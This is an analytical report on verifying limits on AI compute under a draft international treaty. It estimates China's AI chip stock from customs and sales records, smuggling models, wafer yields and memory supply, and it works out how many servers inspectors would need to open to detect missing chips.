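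The paper concludes that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly. In the worst case, a verifier that had confirmed the declared number format still couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity in that format. With several more checks and some favorable assumptions, the figure fell to about 6%. One of those checks requires observing the chip's clock speed, and no method for doing that is ready to use. The measurements come from individual A100s, so the figures for newer chips or a whole data center could be quite different.

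The ceiling on a site's compute is more useful when the treaty's limit is higher. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP and the site had H100s running at 16 bits, 90 days of readings would be enough to show that the site had stayed under it. The verifier would have to keep adding up the readings, because the ceiling would pass 10²⁷ after 164 days. If the limit were 10²⁵, the site would use enough electricity to reach it in 39 hours, and the readings could show compliance only if the site was nearly idle. The draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴ would be even harder to check, because a meter error of 0.2% is already equivalent to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the 90 days.

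The ceiling could also help with what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips did, the verifier checks those jobs, and both compare the total with the most computation the site could have done. If the difference is small, the site had no capacity left for a forbidden training run. But the difference is large even when the operator is honest, because chips wait for data and for one another. Suppose the operator of the 100-megawatt site declares all of its work, which comes to 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The remaining 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is unused capacity, but the verifier can't tell from the meter that it wasn't a second training run larger than the declared one.

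## Customs and sales records as evidence of chip numbers

Sales and customs records can show the number and model of chips, which a power meter can't, and they exist before anyone installs the chips. When the seller is abroad, a foreign government can often get these records without the host country's consent.

### From revenue to chips

Chip companies publish their revenue, but rarely how many chips of each model they sold. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data center revenue for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from other customers. That breakdown gives no chip models, so an analyst has to estimate each model's share of the revenue and then calculate:

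number of chips = revenue from the model ÷ average price

Nvidia's sales to China are a small example of how sales records can be used to estimate chip numbers. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reports that the company shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper-generation products to China in one quarter. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (Caixin, 2026) identifies the product as the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. If an H200 cost $25,000, Nvidia shipped about 96,000 of them. The estimate would rise to 120,000 at a price of $20,000 and fall to 80,000 at $30,000.

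A wrong guess about the model would cause a larger error. Nvidia's H20, a weaker Hopper chip designed to comply with earlier export rules, sold for about $12,000 each. If the $2.4 billion had been spent on H20s, it would have bought 200,000 chips but only about 30,000 H100e of computing power, instead of 96,000.

Company totals are also too coarse to reveal a small diversion of chips. Ten thousand H100s, roughly the number below which satellites start to miss a data center, would cost about $250 million, or 0.2% of Nvidia's data center revenue for one quarter.

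Nvidia's revenue figures often show a chip's first buyer, which may be a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro. The server maker's shipment records list complete machines, typically with eight AI chips each, and the customer that received them. But they don't show what the customer did with the machines, and the largest smuggling case so far involves servers that a customer allegedly passed on to China.

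### Customs codes and mirror statistics

Customs agencies record traded goods by code. Most countries take the first six digits from a shared classification called the Harmonized System and add more digits of their own. Code 8542.31 covers processors of every kind, from AI chips to the controller in a washing machine. An AI chip mounted on a circuit board may fall under 8473.30, for computer parts, and a complete server under 8471, for computers.

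Analysts can look for AI chips in a single shipment by dividing its value by the number of items, since few other processors cost thousands of dollars. This doesn't work for the published total under a customs code, which can combine AI chips with many cheaper ones. Suppose a country imports 1,000 AI chips at $25,000 each and a million controllers at $5 each under the same code. The average price is about $30, which gives little sign of the AI chips even though they make up five-sixths of the value.

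Mirror statistics compare the exports that one country reports sending to another with the imports that the other country reports receiving. A gap can reveal goods that one side hid or undervalued. It can also have innocent causes:

- Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values usually don't.
- Goods may leave in one month and arrive in the next.
- Goods that pass through Hong Kong or Singapore may have one destination in the exporter's records and a different origin in the importer's.
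- The two countries may put the same product under different codes.

The comparison also works only if at least one side recorded the trade correctly. If a smuggler declares AI chips as ordinary computer parts when they leave Malaysia, and the importer uses the same description in China, the two records will match. They will also match if neither customs agency knows about the shipment.

Comparing a company's imports with the chips at its sites can show how many are unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. Nvidia had cataloged equipment containing about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 doesn't prove that any chips went to China, and Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that none did. But verifiers can use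 import records in this way to decide where to look, especially if inspectors can then check serial numbers.

### Counting China's compute by source

The most detailed public attempt to count China's AI chips from such records is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), by Aqib Zakaria. It divides the compute available to Chinese users into four parts:

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end |
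|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Foreign chips rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 3.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 7.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 2.7 |

The estimate for legal imports is the most precise because the sellers are public companies and Nvidia made special models for China to comply with export rules. Nearly every H20 sold was meant for China, so the number sold is roughly the number that went there. But Nvidia sold the older A100 worldwide, and uncertainty about how many went to China accounts for most of the estimate's range.

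The H20 also shows how much the choice of unit matters. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which made up 76% of its legally imported AI chips but only 48% of those chips' total computing speed. Zakaria adds that an H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished models, because it has high memory bandwidth for its speed. An H20 would still count for little under a limit on H100e.

For Chinese-made chips, Zakaria relies partly on company reports. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e, and nine smaller companies account for the rest. The number of chips is less certain than for Nvidia. The conversion to H100e is also less certain, because few outsiders have tested whether the chips reach their advertised speed. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek that Huawei's 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. Zakaria's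 figures imply 77%.

Rented compute is the largest part, and no Chinese customs record covers it because the chips never enter China. Zakaria used reports and tender documents to estimate the size of each project, mostly in Southeast Asia, then added an allowance for undiscovered ones. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would say.

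The interval for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million chips, is probably too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four estimates' low ends and high ends, so the true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. The total counts every chip sold, including those that have since failed, so the number in working order is lower.

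### A second estimate with the same answer

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by Nick Corvino, starts from what Chinese AI services need instead of what companies sold. It also arrives at 2.8 million H100e, and the two authors did not compare numbers until both had finished. Their close agreement depends heavily on one assumption, so it is weaker confirmation than it appears.

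Corvino first estimated that running AI models for users in China and abroad requires 237,000 H100e working continuously. This covers chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendations and surveillance, among other uses. Chips that serve users are often idle, for example at night, so he assumed that they work 55% of the time. He then added 128,000 H100e for training:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000 H100e

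This is his estimate of the fewest chips that could do the work. To get from there to all the chips China has acquired, he assumed "whole-fleet utilization" of 20%, to allow for chips in transit, in reserve or not yet fully online:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

He based the 20% utilization figure on conversations and published guesses, and considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The supply-side interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million corresponds to utilization of 31% down to 12%, so the demand-side method could have agreed with almost any total in that interval.

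The last step also seems to count some idle time twice. Corvino defines whole-fleet utilization as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at that moment. His training total of 298 million H100e-hours a year would keep only about 34,000 H100e busy on average. Adding the 237,000 serving users brings the number in use to about 271,000. Dividing this by the 20% utilization rate gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published result.

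An official total is another possible check. A reader commenting on Zakaria's article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's count of 1.8 million H100e inside China. If it is for 8-bit operations, it equals only about 800,000. Such a total is hard to use unless the government also explains how it was calculated.

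### Estimating what smugglers leave out of the records

Estimates of smuggled chips have the widest range because the people involved try to avoid leaving records. Epoch AI estimated the number in April 2026 with two models, one based on chips leaving legitimate suppliers and the other on chips for sale in China. Both models use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random values for each uncertain input to produce a range of possible totals.

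For the first model, Epoch AI collected allegations about diverted or missing chips from indictments and news investigations. These add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Almost 90% of the computing speed comes from two cases, Megaspeed and a US prosecution alleging that Supermicro employees sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company that sent many of them on to China. Epoch AI then reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false or chips that may not have arrived, and increased it to account for undiscovered cases.

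Estimating total smuggling from known cases requires an assumption about the share that has been detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same known cases would imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%. The model's median estimate of smuggled compute is 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

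The second model multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found between dozens and about a hundred sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI assumed that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI also allowed for buyers who import chips without a broker. The model's median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

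Epoch AI combined the two models by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the first. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The high end is about 5.5 times the low end, compared with nine or ten times in the separate models. This narrower range is justified only to the extent that the models' errors differ, and some of their evidence overlaps. Several cases appear in both models, and the chips that reporters saw on sale may include some of those in the Supermicro case.

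Zakaria's estimate of 452,000 H100e is lower than Epoch AI's mostly because of different assumptions about which chips people smuggled. Epoch AI's estimate is 23% higher in number of chips but 47% higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Dollar figures don't resolve the difference. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the normal price, so the same reported value could correspond to very different numbers of chips.

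The Supermicro case also shows how much one prosecution can change these estimates, even for a past year. Before the charges became public, Zakaria's model gave a median of 240,000 H100e smuggled in 2025. Adding the alleged shipments raised the median by 30%, to 312,000.

The low end of Epoch AI's interval, 290,000 H100e, is perhaps the most important number for a treaty. That is enough to fill 29 sites of 10,000 H100e each, and satellites might miss all of them. American export controls have been in force since 2022, carry criminal penalties and apply to a market with one dominant supplier. A treaty that relied on sales records alone would have to work much better than those controls have.

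### How many chips have a known owner?

Researchers can trace most of the world's AI compute to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100e, or 78%, in the data available in mid-2026. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

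This is much better coverage than data center maps provided at the time, because chip sales leave records even when nobody knows which building the chips went to. But a verifier who knows that Microsoft owns a chip still doesn't know where it is or which customer is using it. A smuggled chip may also still be listed under the foreign company that first bought it, even though that company no longer has it.

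The untraced 3.36 million H100e would be enough to fill more than 300 sites of 10,000 H100e each. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary use by companies too small for researchers to study one by one. If a treaty required owners to register their chips, inspectors could quickly reduce the untraced number by comparing the register with sales records. They would still have to account for each chip that a manufacturer had sold but no owner had registered.

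### The shrinking share of chips that cross a border

Sales and customs records covered most of China's AI chips when nearly all of them came from Nvidia. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). Huang has a commercial interest in showing that the controls hurt Nvidia, but few people dispute that the company dominated the market.

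Nvidia's share of AI chip shipments in China had fallen to 34% by the first half of 2026, according to estimates from the market research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). IDC estimates that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips there in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Four other Chinese suppliers had a combined share of 19%. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, also puts the Chinese companies' combined share above half.

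These shares count chips, and the shares of computing speed could be very different. Xiao (2026), in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%*, notes that IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included advanced chips such as the B200. The table shows what three possible answers would mean if all of Huawei's chips were 910Cs, at 0.76 H100e each:

| If all of Nvidia's chips were | Nvidia's total | Huawei's total | Nvidia's share of the two |
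|---|---|---|---|
| H20s | 101,000 H100e | 435,000 H100e | 19% |
| H200s | 678,000 H100e | 435,000 H100e | 61% |
| B200s | 1.7 million H100e | 435,000 H100e | 80% |

IDC's figures clearly show that foreign suppliers are selling a smaller share of the chips, but they don't show how far those suppliers' share of the compute has fallen, because the true mix of chips is unknown.

Zakaria's rough count puts the compute inside China at 1.8 million H100e. Legal imports make up about 25% of this, smuggled chips another 25% and Chinese-made chips 50%. Foreign sellers' records therefore cover about a quarter of the total with reasonable accuracy. Legal imports make up only 16% of the compute available to Chinese users if chips they rent abroad are included.

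That share is likely to keep falling, because legal imports have almost stopped. The US government approved sales of the H200 in December 2025, but by the time deliveries could begin, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, after $2.4 billion of sales in the previous quarter. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia assumes no revenue from data center chips in China in its forecast for the next quarter.

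A new licensing rule could improve the records of rented compute. Tao and Chi report that the US Commerce Department filed a rule in November requiring licenses for certain advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The rule also covers some cases of data centers abroad providing large amounts of compute to companies based in China. License applications would give the US government names and quantities that Zakaria had to guess. But they would not cover Chinese chips, and companies could try to avoid scrutiny by renting through intermediaries.

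### What border records can still show

Chinese AI chips still depend on some foreign products, so customs records can provide indirect evidence of how many chips are made. High-bandwidth memory is probably the most useful product to track. Koopmanschap and Barten name only three companies that make it for advanced AI chips: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that go into chips, in 2025. It expected Huawei to complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a memory shortage, according to McGuire. While memory is that scarce, the amount China imports limits how many chips it can finish.

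Customs totals are a poor measure of China's imports of high-bandwidth memory. Code 8542.32 doesn't separate it from the ordinary memory chips in phones and laptops. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, so any that arrives now may be smuggled or disguised. It can also arrive legally inside another product, such as the H200, which contains a type of memory that American companies may not export to China on its own. A customs agency would record the whole chip or server, not the memory inside it. The three manufacturers' sales records would be much more informative if their governments required them to share the data.

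Dies have crossed the border too. McGuire reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the Huawei chips in Zakaria's count would need about 1.9 million dies. TSMC could have supplied all of these, even after considerable production losses. Many chips that analysts count as domestic may therefore have left a record at a foreign factory. Huawei will eventually use up that stock, and dies made in China will leave no foreign record.

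Chipmaking machines have their own customs heading, 8486, and the most advanced come from very few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Records of machine sales can show when a Chinese factory is expanding, often well before it produces more chips. But most of these machines can make processors for phones and cars as well as for AI, and a factory may buy them years before it uses them. Imports of silicon wafers and specialized chemicals are also hard to tie to AI chips, because every kind of chip requires them.

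## Counting wafers, die area and memory when chips are made at home

Outsiders have no border records for chips made in China, so they have to estimate the number from the factories' capacity, using several figures that only the manufacturers know for certain.

### From wafers to finished chips

Factories print logic dies, the parts of a chip that do the arithmetic, on round silicon wafers 300 millimeters across, and then cut the wafers up. Analysts measure capacity in wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter production each month. Yield is the share of dies that work. A packaging plant then joins the good dies to stacks of memory, and loses some more in the process. The supply of dies therefore allows

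chips from dies = wafers × share used for AI chips × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

The supply of memory allows

chips from memory = memory stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

and output can't exceed the smaller result.

The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, according to Epoch AI. A wafer holds about 143 of these dies after a standard correction for the space wasted at its round edge, compared with 177 if its whole area could be used.

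No outsider knows the yield at SMIC, the contract manufacturer that makes Huawei's dies in China. To show how yield falls with size, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

so a 70% yield on the phone chip implies 0.26 defects per cm². At that density, 35% of the 400 mm² dies would work. For the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, the yield would be only 18%, which is probably why Huawei switched to smaller ones. A better process would change the result a great deal. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) uses 0.1 defects per cm² in its model of AI chip production, and by the formula above that would give a yield of 67% for a 400 mm² die.

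For capacity, SemiAnalysis offers a conservative estimate. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put SMIC's most advanced production lines at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If 15% of the 2026 wafers went to the Ascend 950 and 80% of packages worked, a year's output would be

60,000 × 12 × 0.15 × 143 × 0.35 × 0.80 ÷ 2 ≈ 2.2 million chips.

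The inputs could all be quite different:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 45,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 1.8 |
| Share used for Ascend | 5% | 15% | 25% | 5.0 |
| Die yield | 23% | 35% | 52% | 2.3 |
| Packaging yield | 70% | 80% | 90% | 1.3 |
| Chips per year | 0.3 million | 2.2 million | 8.0 million | 26 |

The die yields correspond to phone-chip yields of 60%, 70% and 80%, so modest uncertainty about a small chip's yield more than doubles the range for a large one. The ranges for the share and packaging are illustrative, although the highest case uses 20,000 wafers a month, the most that Patel and colleagues think Ascend production would need. The 26-fold range assumes every input is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be about sevenfold, mostly from uncertainty in the share.

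Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM in 2026 is enough for only about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version of the 950 that uses HBM. That is below even the lowest figure in the table, so an analyst who knew the memory supply could estimate output of this version without knowing SMIC's yield.

### Why published estimates differ

The main estimates of Huawei's 2025 output nearly agree. Patel and colleagues estimate 805,000 chips, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. The agreement is weak confirmation because Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm. Patel and colleagues reject a reported figure of 200,000 as far too low.

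The figures for 2026 are further apart, largely because they count different things:

- Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They assumed that no smuggled memory arrived.
- Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives a plan for up to 1.6 million dies, including dies already in stock. That is enough for at most 800,000 chips with two dies each.
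- RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, gives a plan for about 750,000 chips, but only of the 950PR, the version of the 950 without HBM.
- Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips of all types. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, summarize the analysis.

Epoch AI reaches its total by working out which memory each type of chip could use. It counts 750,000 950PRs with ordinary memory, 430,000 910Cs with foreign HBM, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. Together they provide about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the compute Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship.

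Stockpiles explain why Huawei could make so many chips before Chinese factories were ready. Engineers who took the 910C apart found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Patel and colleagues say that output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the 2.9 million TSMC dies, which they expected Huawei to use up by mid-2026. An observer counting only SMIC's wafers would have missed these chips.

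Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the single month between the announcement of American export controls and their enforcement. Epoch AI estimates how much was left for 2026 by assuming that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, and subtracting what it had used. A 910B takes four stacks and a 910C takes eight, and Epoch AI assumes that 20% of packages failed:

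(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.80 = 7.6 million stacks used

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 910Cs. (Epoch AI adds another 150,000 to allow for memory smuggled in 2025.) Subtracting one large estimate from another magnifies the error. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would be enough for only 150,000 chips.

Sales figures give a partial check. IDC estimates 572,000 Huawei chips for the first half of 2026. At that pace, the year's total would be about 1.1 million, so Epoch AI's total requires a much stronger second half. Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026) gives expected revenue of about $12 billion, or $8,000 per chip if Huawei sells 1.5 million. This is well below the roughly $20,000 that Epoch AI thinks a 950DT costs, but the revenue figure reflects orders received by April, and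 Huawei has since raised its prices. That figure may also leave out chips that Huawei keeps for its own data centers.

The newest reports suggest that the figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory may be too high. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reported that in late October CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was still up to two months away from limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM. On November 25, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM from a source it had not named. Without the 240,000 chips, Epoch AI's total would fall to about 1.26 million.

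### What a factory shows from outside

Advanced chip factories are much harder to hide than small data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. Scher and Thiergart expect satellites to detect construction, and Patel and colleagues describe large new cleanrooms (the dust-free halls where chips are made) under construction for Huawei. The owners can be harder to identify than the buildings, since Huawei works through a growing network of shell companies.

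Tool purchases show roughly how fast a company is expanding. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, and in two years it went from buying almost none to being the world's fourth-largest buyer. Purchases of some specialized tools also hint at what a company will make. Huawei plans to stack dies in its AI chips from 2030, and the Dutch company Besi makes machines that bond stacked dies. China accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal. EV Group, which makes another important type of bonding machine, publishes no sales figures.

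These records also have gaps. Chinese companies bought years' worth of tools before export controls took effect, so purchases don't show when the machines will start running. Chinese toolmakers are also replacing foreign ones. Huawei-linked SiCarrier copies foreign tools, and Naura introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026.

Satellite images and tool sales don't show which chips a factory is making. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* explains that Huawei's AI chips compete for SMIC's wafers with phone chips and with AI chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer. Making the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 7% of SMIC's 2026 capacity at a 35% yield. If SMIC used all of its advanced capacity for the Ascend 950, it could supply dies for more than 14 million a year, and the factory would look the same from above. Images and tool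 sales don't show yield either, and a rise from 35% to 52% would increase output by half from the same number of wafers.

### Die area

Die area is among the easiest chip properties to measure. Anyone who obtains a chip can open the package and measure the silicon under a microscope, and the result holds for every chip of that model. This doesn't require Huawei's cooperation, as long as Huawei sells the chip to someone who will pass one on. A model that the Chinese government kept for itself would be harder to get.

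The national total is far less certain than the area per chip, because it also depends on the number of chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's 2026 output contains about 1,430 m² of logic dies, with 572 m² in 910Cs and 856 m² in 950s. The areas per chip may be off by a few percent, but the number of chips could easily be off by a third.

A treaty would also have to define which silicon counts. AI chips contain silicon besides the logic dies, such as communication dies and the base that connects the dies. The definition will matter more if chipmakers stack logic dies on top of each other, which Huawei plans to do in its Ascend chips in 2030 and Nvidia may do in 2028. A limit on the area visible from above would miss half the silicon in a two-layer chip, so the treaty would have to count every layer.

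### Memory

Counting HBM has been attractive because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026 they had 50%, 33% and 18% of world HBM revenue, according to market research that Popa cites. All three are based in South Korea or the United States.

CXMT is starting to give China its own supply of HBM. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. According to the Reuters report that Popa describes, 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E works, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. If CXMT reached 70%, each wafer would yield about three times as much usable memory, and outsiders could not see the change.

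Estimates of China's future HBM supply face the same difficulties as estimates of logic dies. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even then, HBM would use only a fifth of CXMT's capacity, and the rest would go to ordinary memory. CXMT could shift more wafers to HBM, but it would need extra equipment to connect and stack the layers. It could also send that work to Chinese packaging companies, which would give verifiers more places to watch.

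Two timing assumptions cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Epoch AI treats each wafer figure as the level reached at the end of the year, and it allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times in 2026. It expects Huawei's output with Chinese HBM to reach around 1 million H100e that year, about 1% of Nvidia's. These figures are upper limits if logic dies or packaging run short before memory does. For a verifier, the growth matters more than the gap with Nvidia, because a million H100e would fill a hundred sites of 10,000 H100e each without any foreign memory.

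Huawei can also make AI chips without HBM. The 950PR probably uses a slower memory similar to the kind in phones, which CXMT already makes in large amounts. This gives the chip half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei designed it for the stage of running a model that depends least on bandwidth. A limit on HBM would not cover the 950PR, which makes up half of the chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate and about 43% of their computing speed.

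### What inspectors at factories could add

Inspectors inside the factories could replace most of these guesses with counts. Scher and Thiergart propose a register of the plants in the chip supply chain and documents that follow components from one plant to the next. Inspectors would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check whether each factory had the capacity it claimed and whether it was making anything unauthorized. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include tracking chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories.

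| Place | What inspectors could count | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Logic factory | wafers started, product on each wafer, working dies | dies already in stock |
| Memory factory | wafers for HBM, working stacks | stockpiled and smuggled stacks |
| Packaging plant | finished chips of each model | chips packaged at undeclared plants |

The packaging plant is probably the best single place to count AI chips, because every chip passes through one and inspectors wouldn't need to know the yield. A count there would also include chips made from old stockpiles. Inspectors at the logic factory would get earlier warning, since finished chips appear about five months after their wafers enter production.

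Inspectors would need to check scrapped dies carefully. Suppose SMIC's true yield was 35%, but it reported 30% and diverted the extra working dies. Making 1.07 million Ascend 950s requires printing about 7.6 million dies, so the false report would hide 380,000 working ones. With enough memory, these could be made into about 150,000 chips, or 75,000 H100e. To prevent this, inspectors would have to test samples of the rejected dies and watch the factory destroy them. Searching vehicles at the gate, as monitors did at Soviet missile plants, would be a poor substitute, because one wafer carries enough working dies for about 20 chips and is easy to conceal.

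A state would have strong reasons to refuse factory inspections. Yields and production methods are among a chipmaker's most valuable secrets, and the same factories make chips for phones and possibly for weapons. China would also be concerned that inspectors who learned which foreign tools SMIC relied on, or where its memory came from, could help the United States tighten its export controls. If the rules were equal, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have to open their companies' plants too. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that monitoring compute may be politically difficult because of the access it requires.

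The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require any factory that inspectors can't monitor to stop making AI chips. It would also allow a cap on the world's yearly output, so that no country could build up spare capacity and quickly break out of the agreement. But without access to a factory that also makes phone chips, a verifier couldn't easily confirm that AI chip production had stopped.

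Inspectors might get access more easily as part of a trade. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington to loosen its controls on HBM during trade talks, so the United States has something to offer in return for inspections. That offer will lose value as CXMT's output grows.

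## What inspectors could count inside a data center

A government that keeps foreign inspectors out of its chip factories might still let them into its data centers, where they could count chips directly without estimating yields or cooling capacity. But the count would cover only the sites they could enter, and a government that controlled what they saw could distort the count.

### The declaration and the building

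An inspection starts with the host's declaration. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give each state 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and would require it to update the register at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. For a site with 100,000 H100s, it would list 12,500 servers with eight chips each, which would fill 3,125 racks if each rack held four servers.

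Inspectors would then compare the building with its design. Baker and colleagues take this step from the IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. A hidden room for 1,000 H100s would need about 200 square meters, which inspectors could find by measuring the building inside and out. It would also need about 1.5 megawatts, so they could look for it by following the power cables and cooling pipes. This is much easier before the builders close the walls and floors.

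One person could count all 3,125 racks in about nine hours, at ten seconds a rack. But a rack with its lights on may not contain the declared chips, because the host could have moved them to a secret site and left dummy boards behind, or swapped them for faster ones. Inspectors therefore need to open some of the servers and compare the chips with the register.

Inspectors also need to sample from both the register and the building, as warehouse auditors do. Looking for registered servers in the building can reveal missing chips, and checking installed racks against the register can reveal unregistered ones.

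### How many servers to open

Call a server false if its contents don't match the register, and let *p* be the share of servers that are false. If inspectors open *n* servers at random from a very large number, the chance that they find no false ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

If 1% of the servers are false, the formula gives 299 checks. That is about right for 12,500 servers or for a million, because the total hardly matters when it is large. The number of checks depends mainly on the share of servers that are false, p, and is roughly 3 ÷ p. If only 0.1% are false, inspectors need 2,995 checks.

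The table applies this to the site with 12,500 servers. The numbers are slightly lower than the formula gives because inspectors would not open the same server twice.

| H100s missing | False servers | Share of all servers | Servers to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 10% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 1% | 295 |
| 80 | 10 | 0.08% | 3,235 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.024% | 7,895 |

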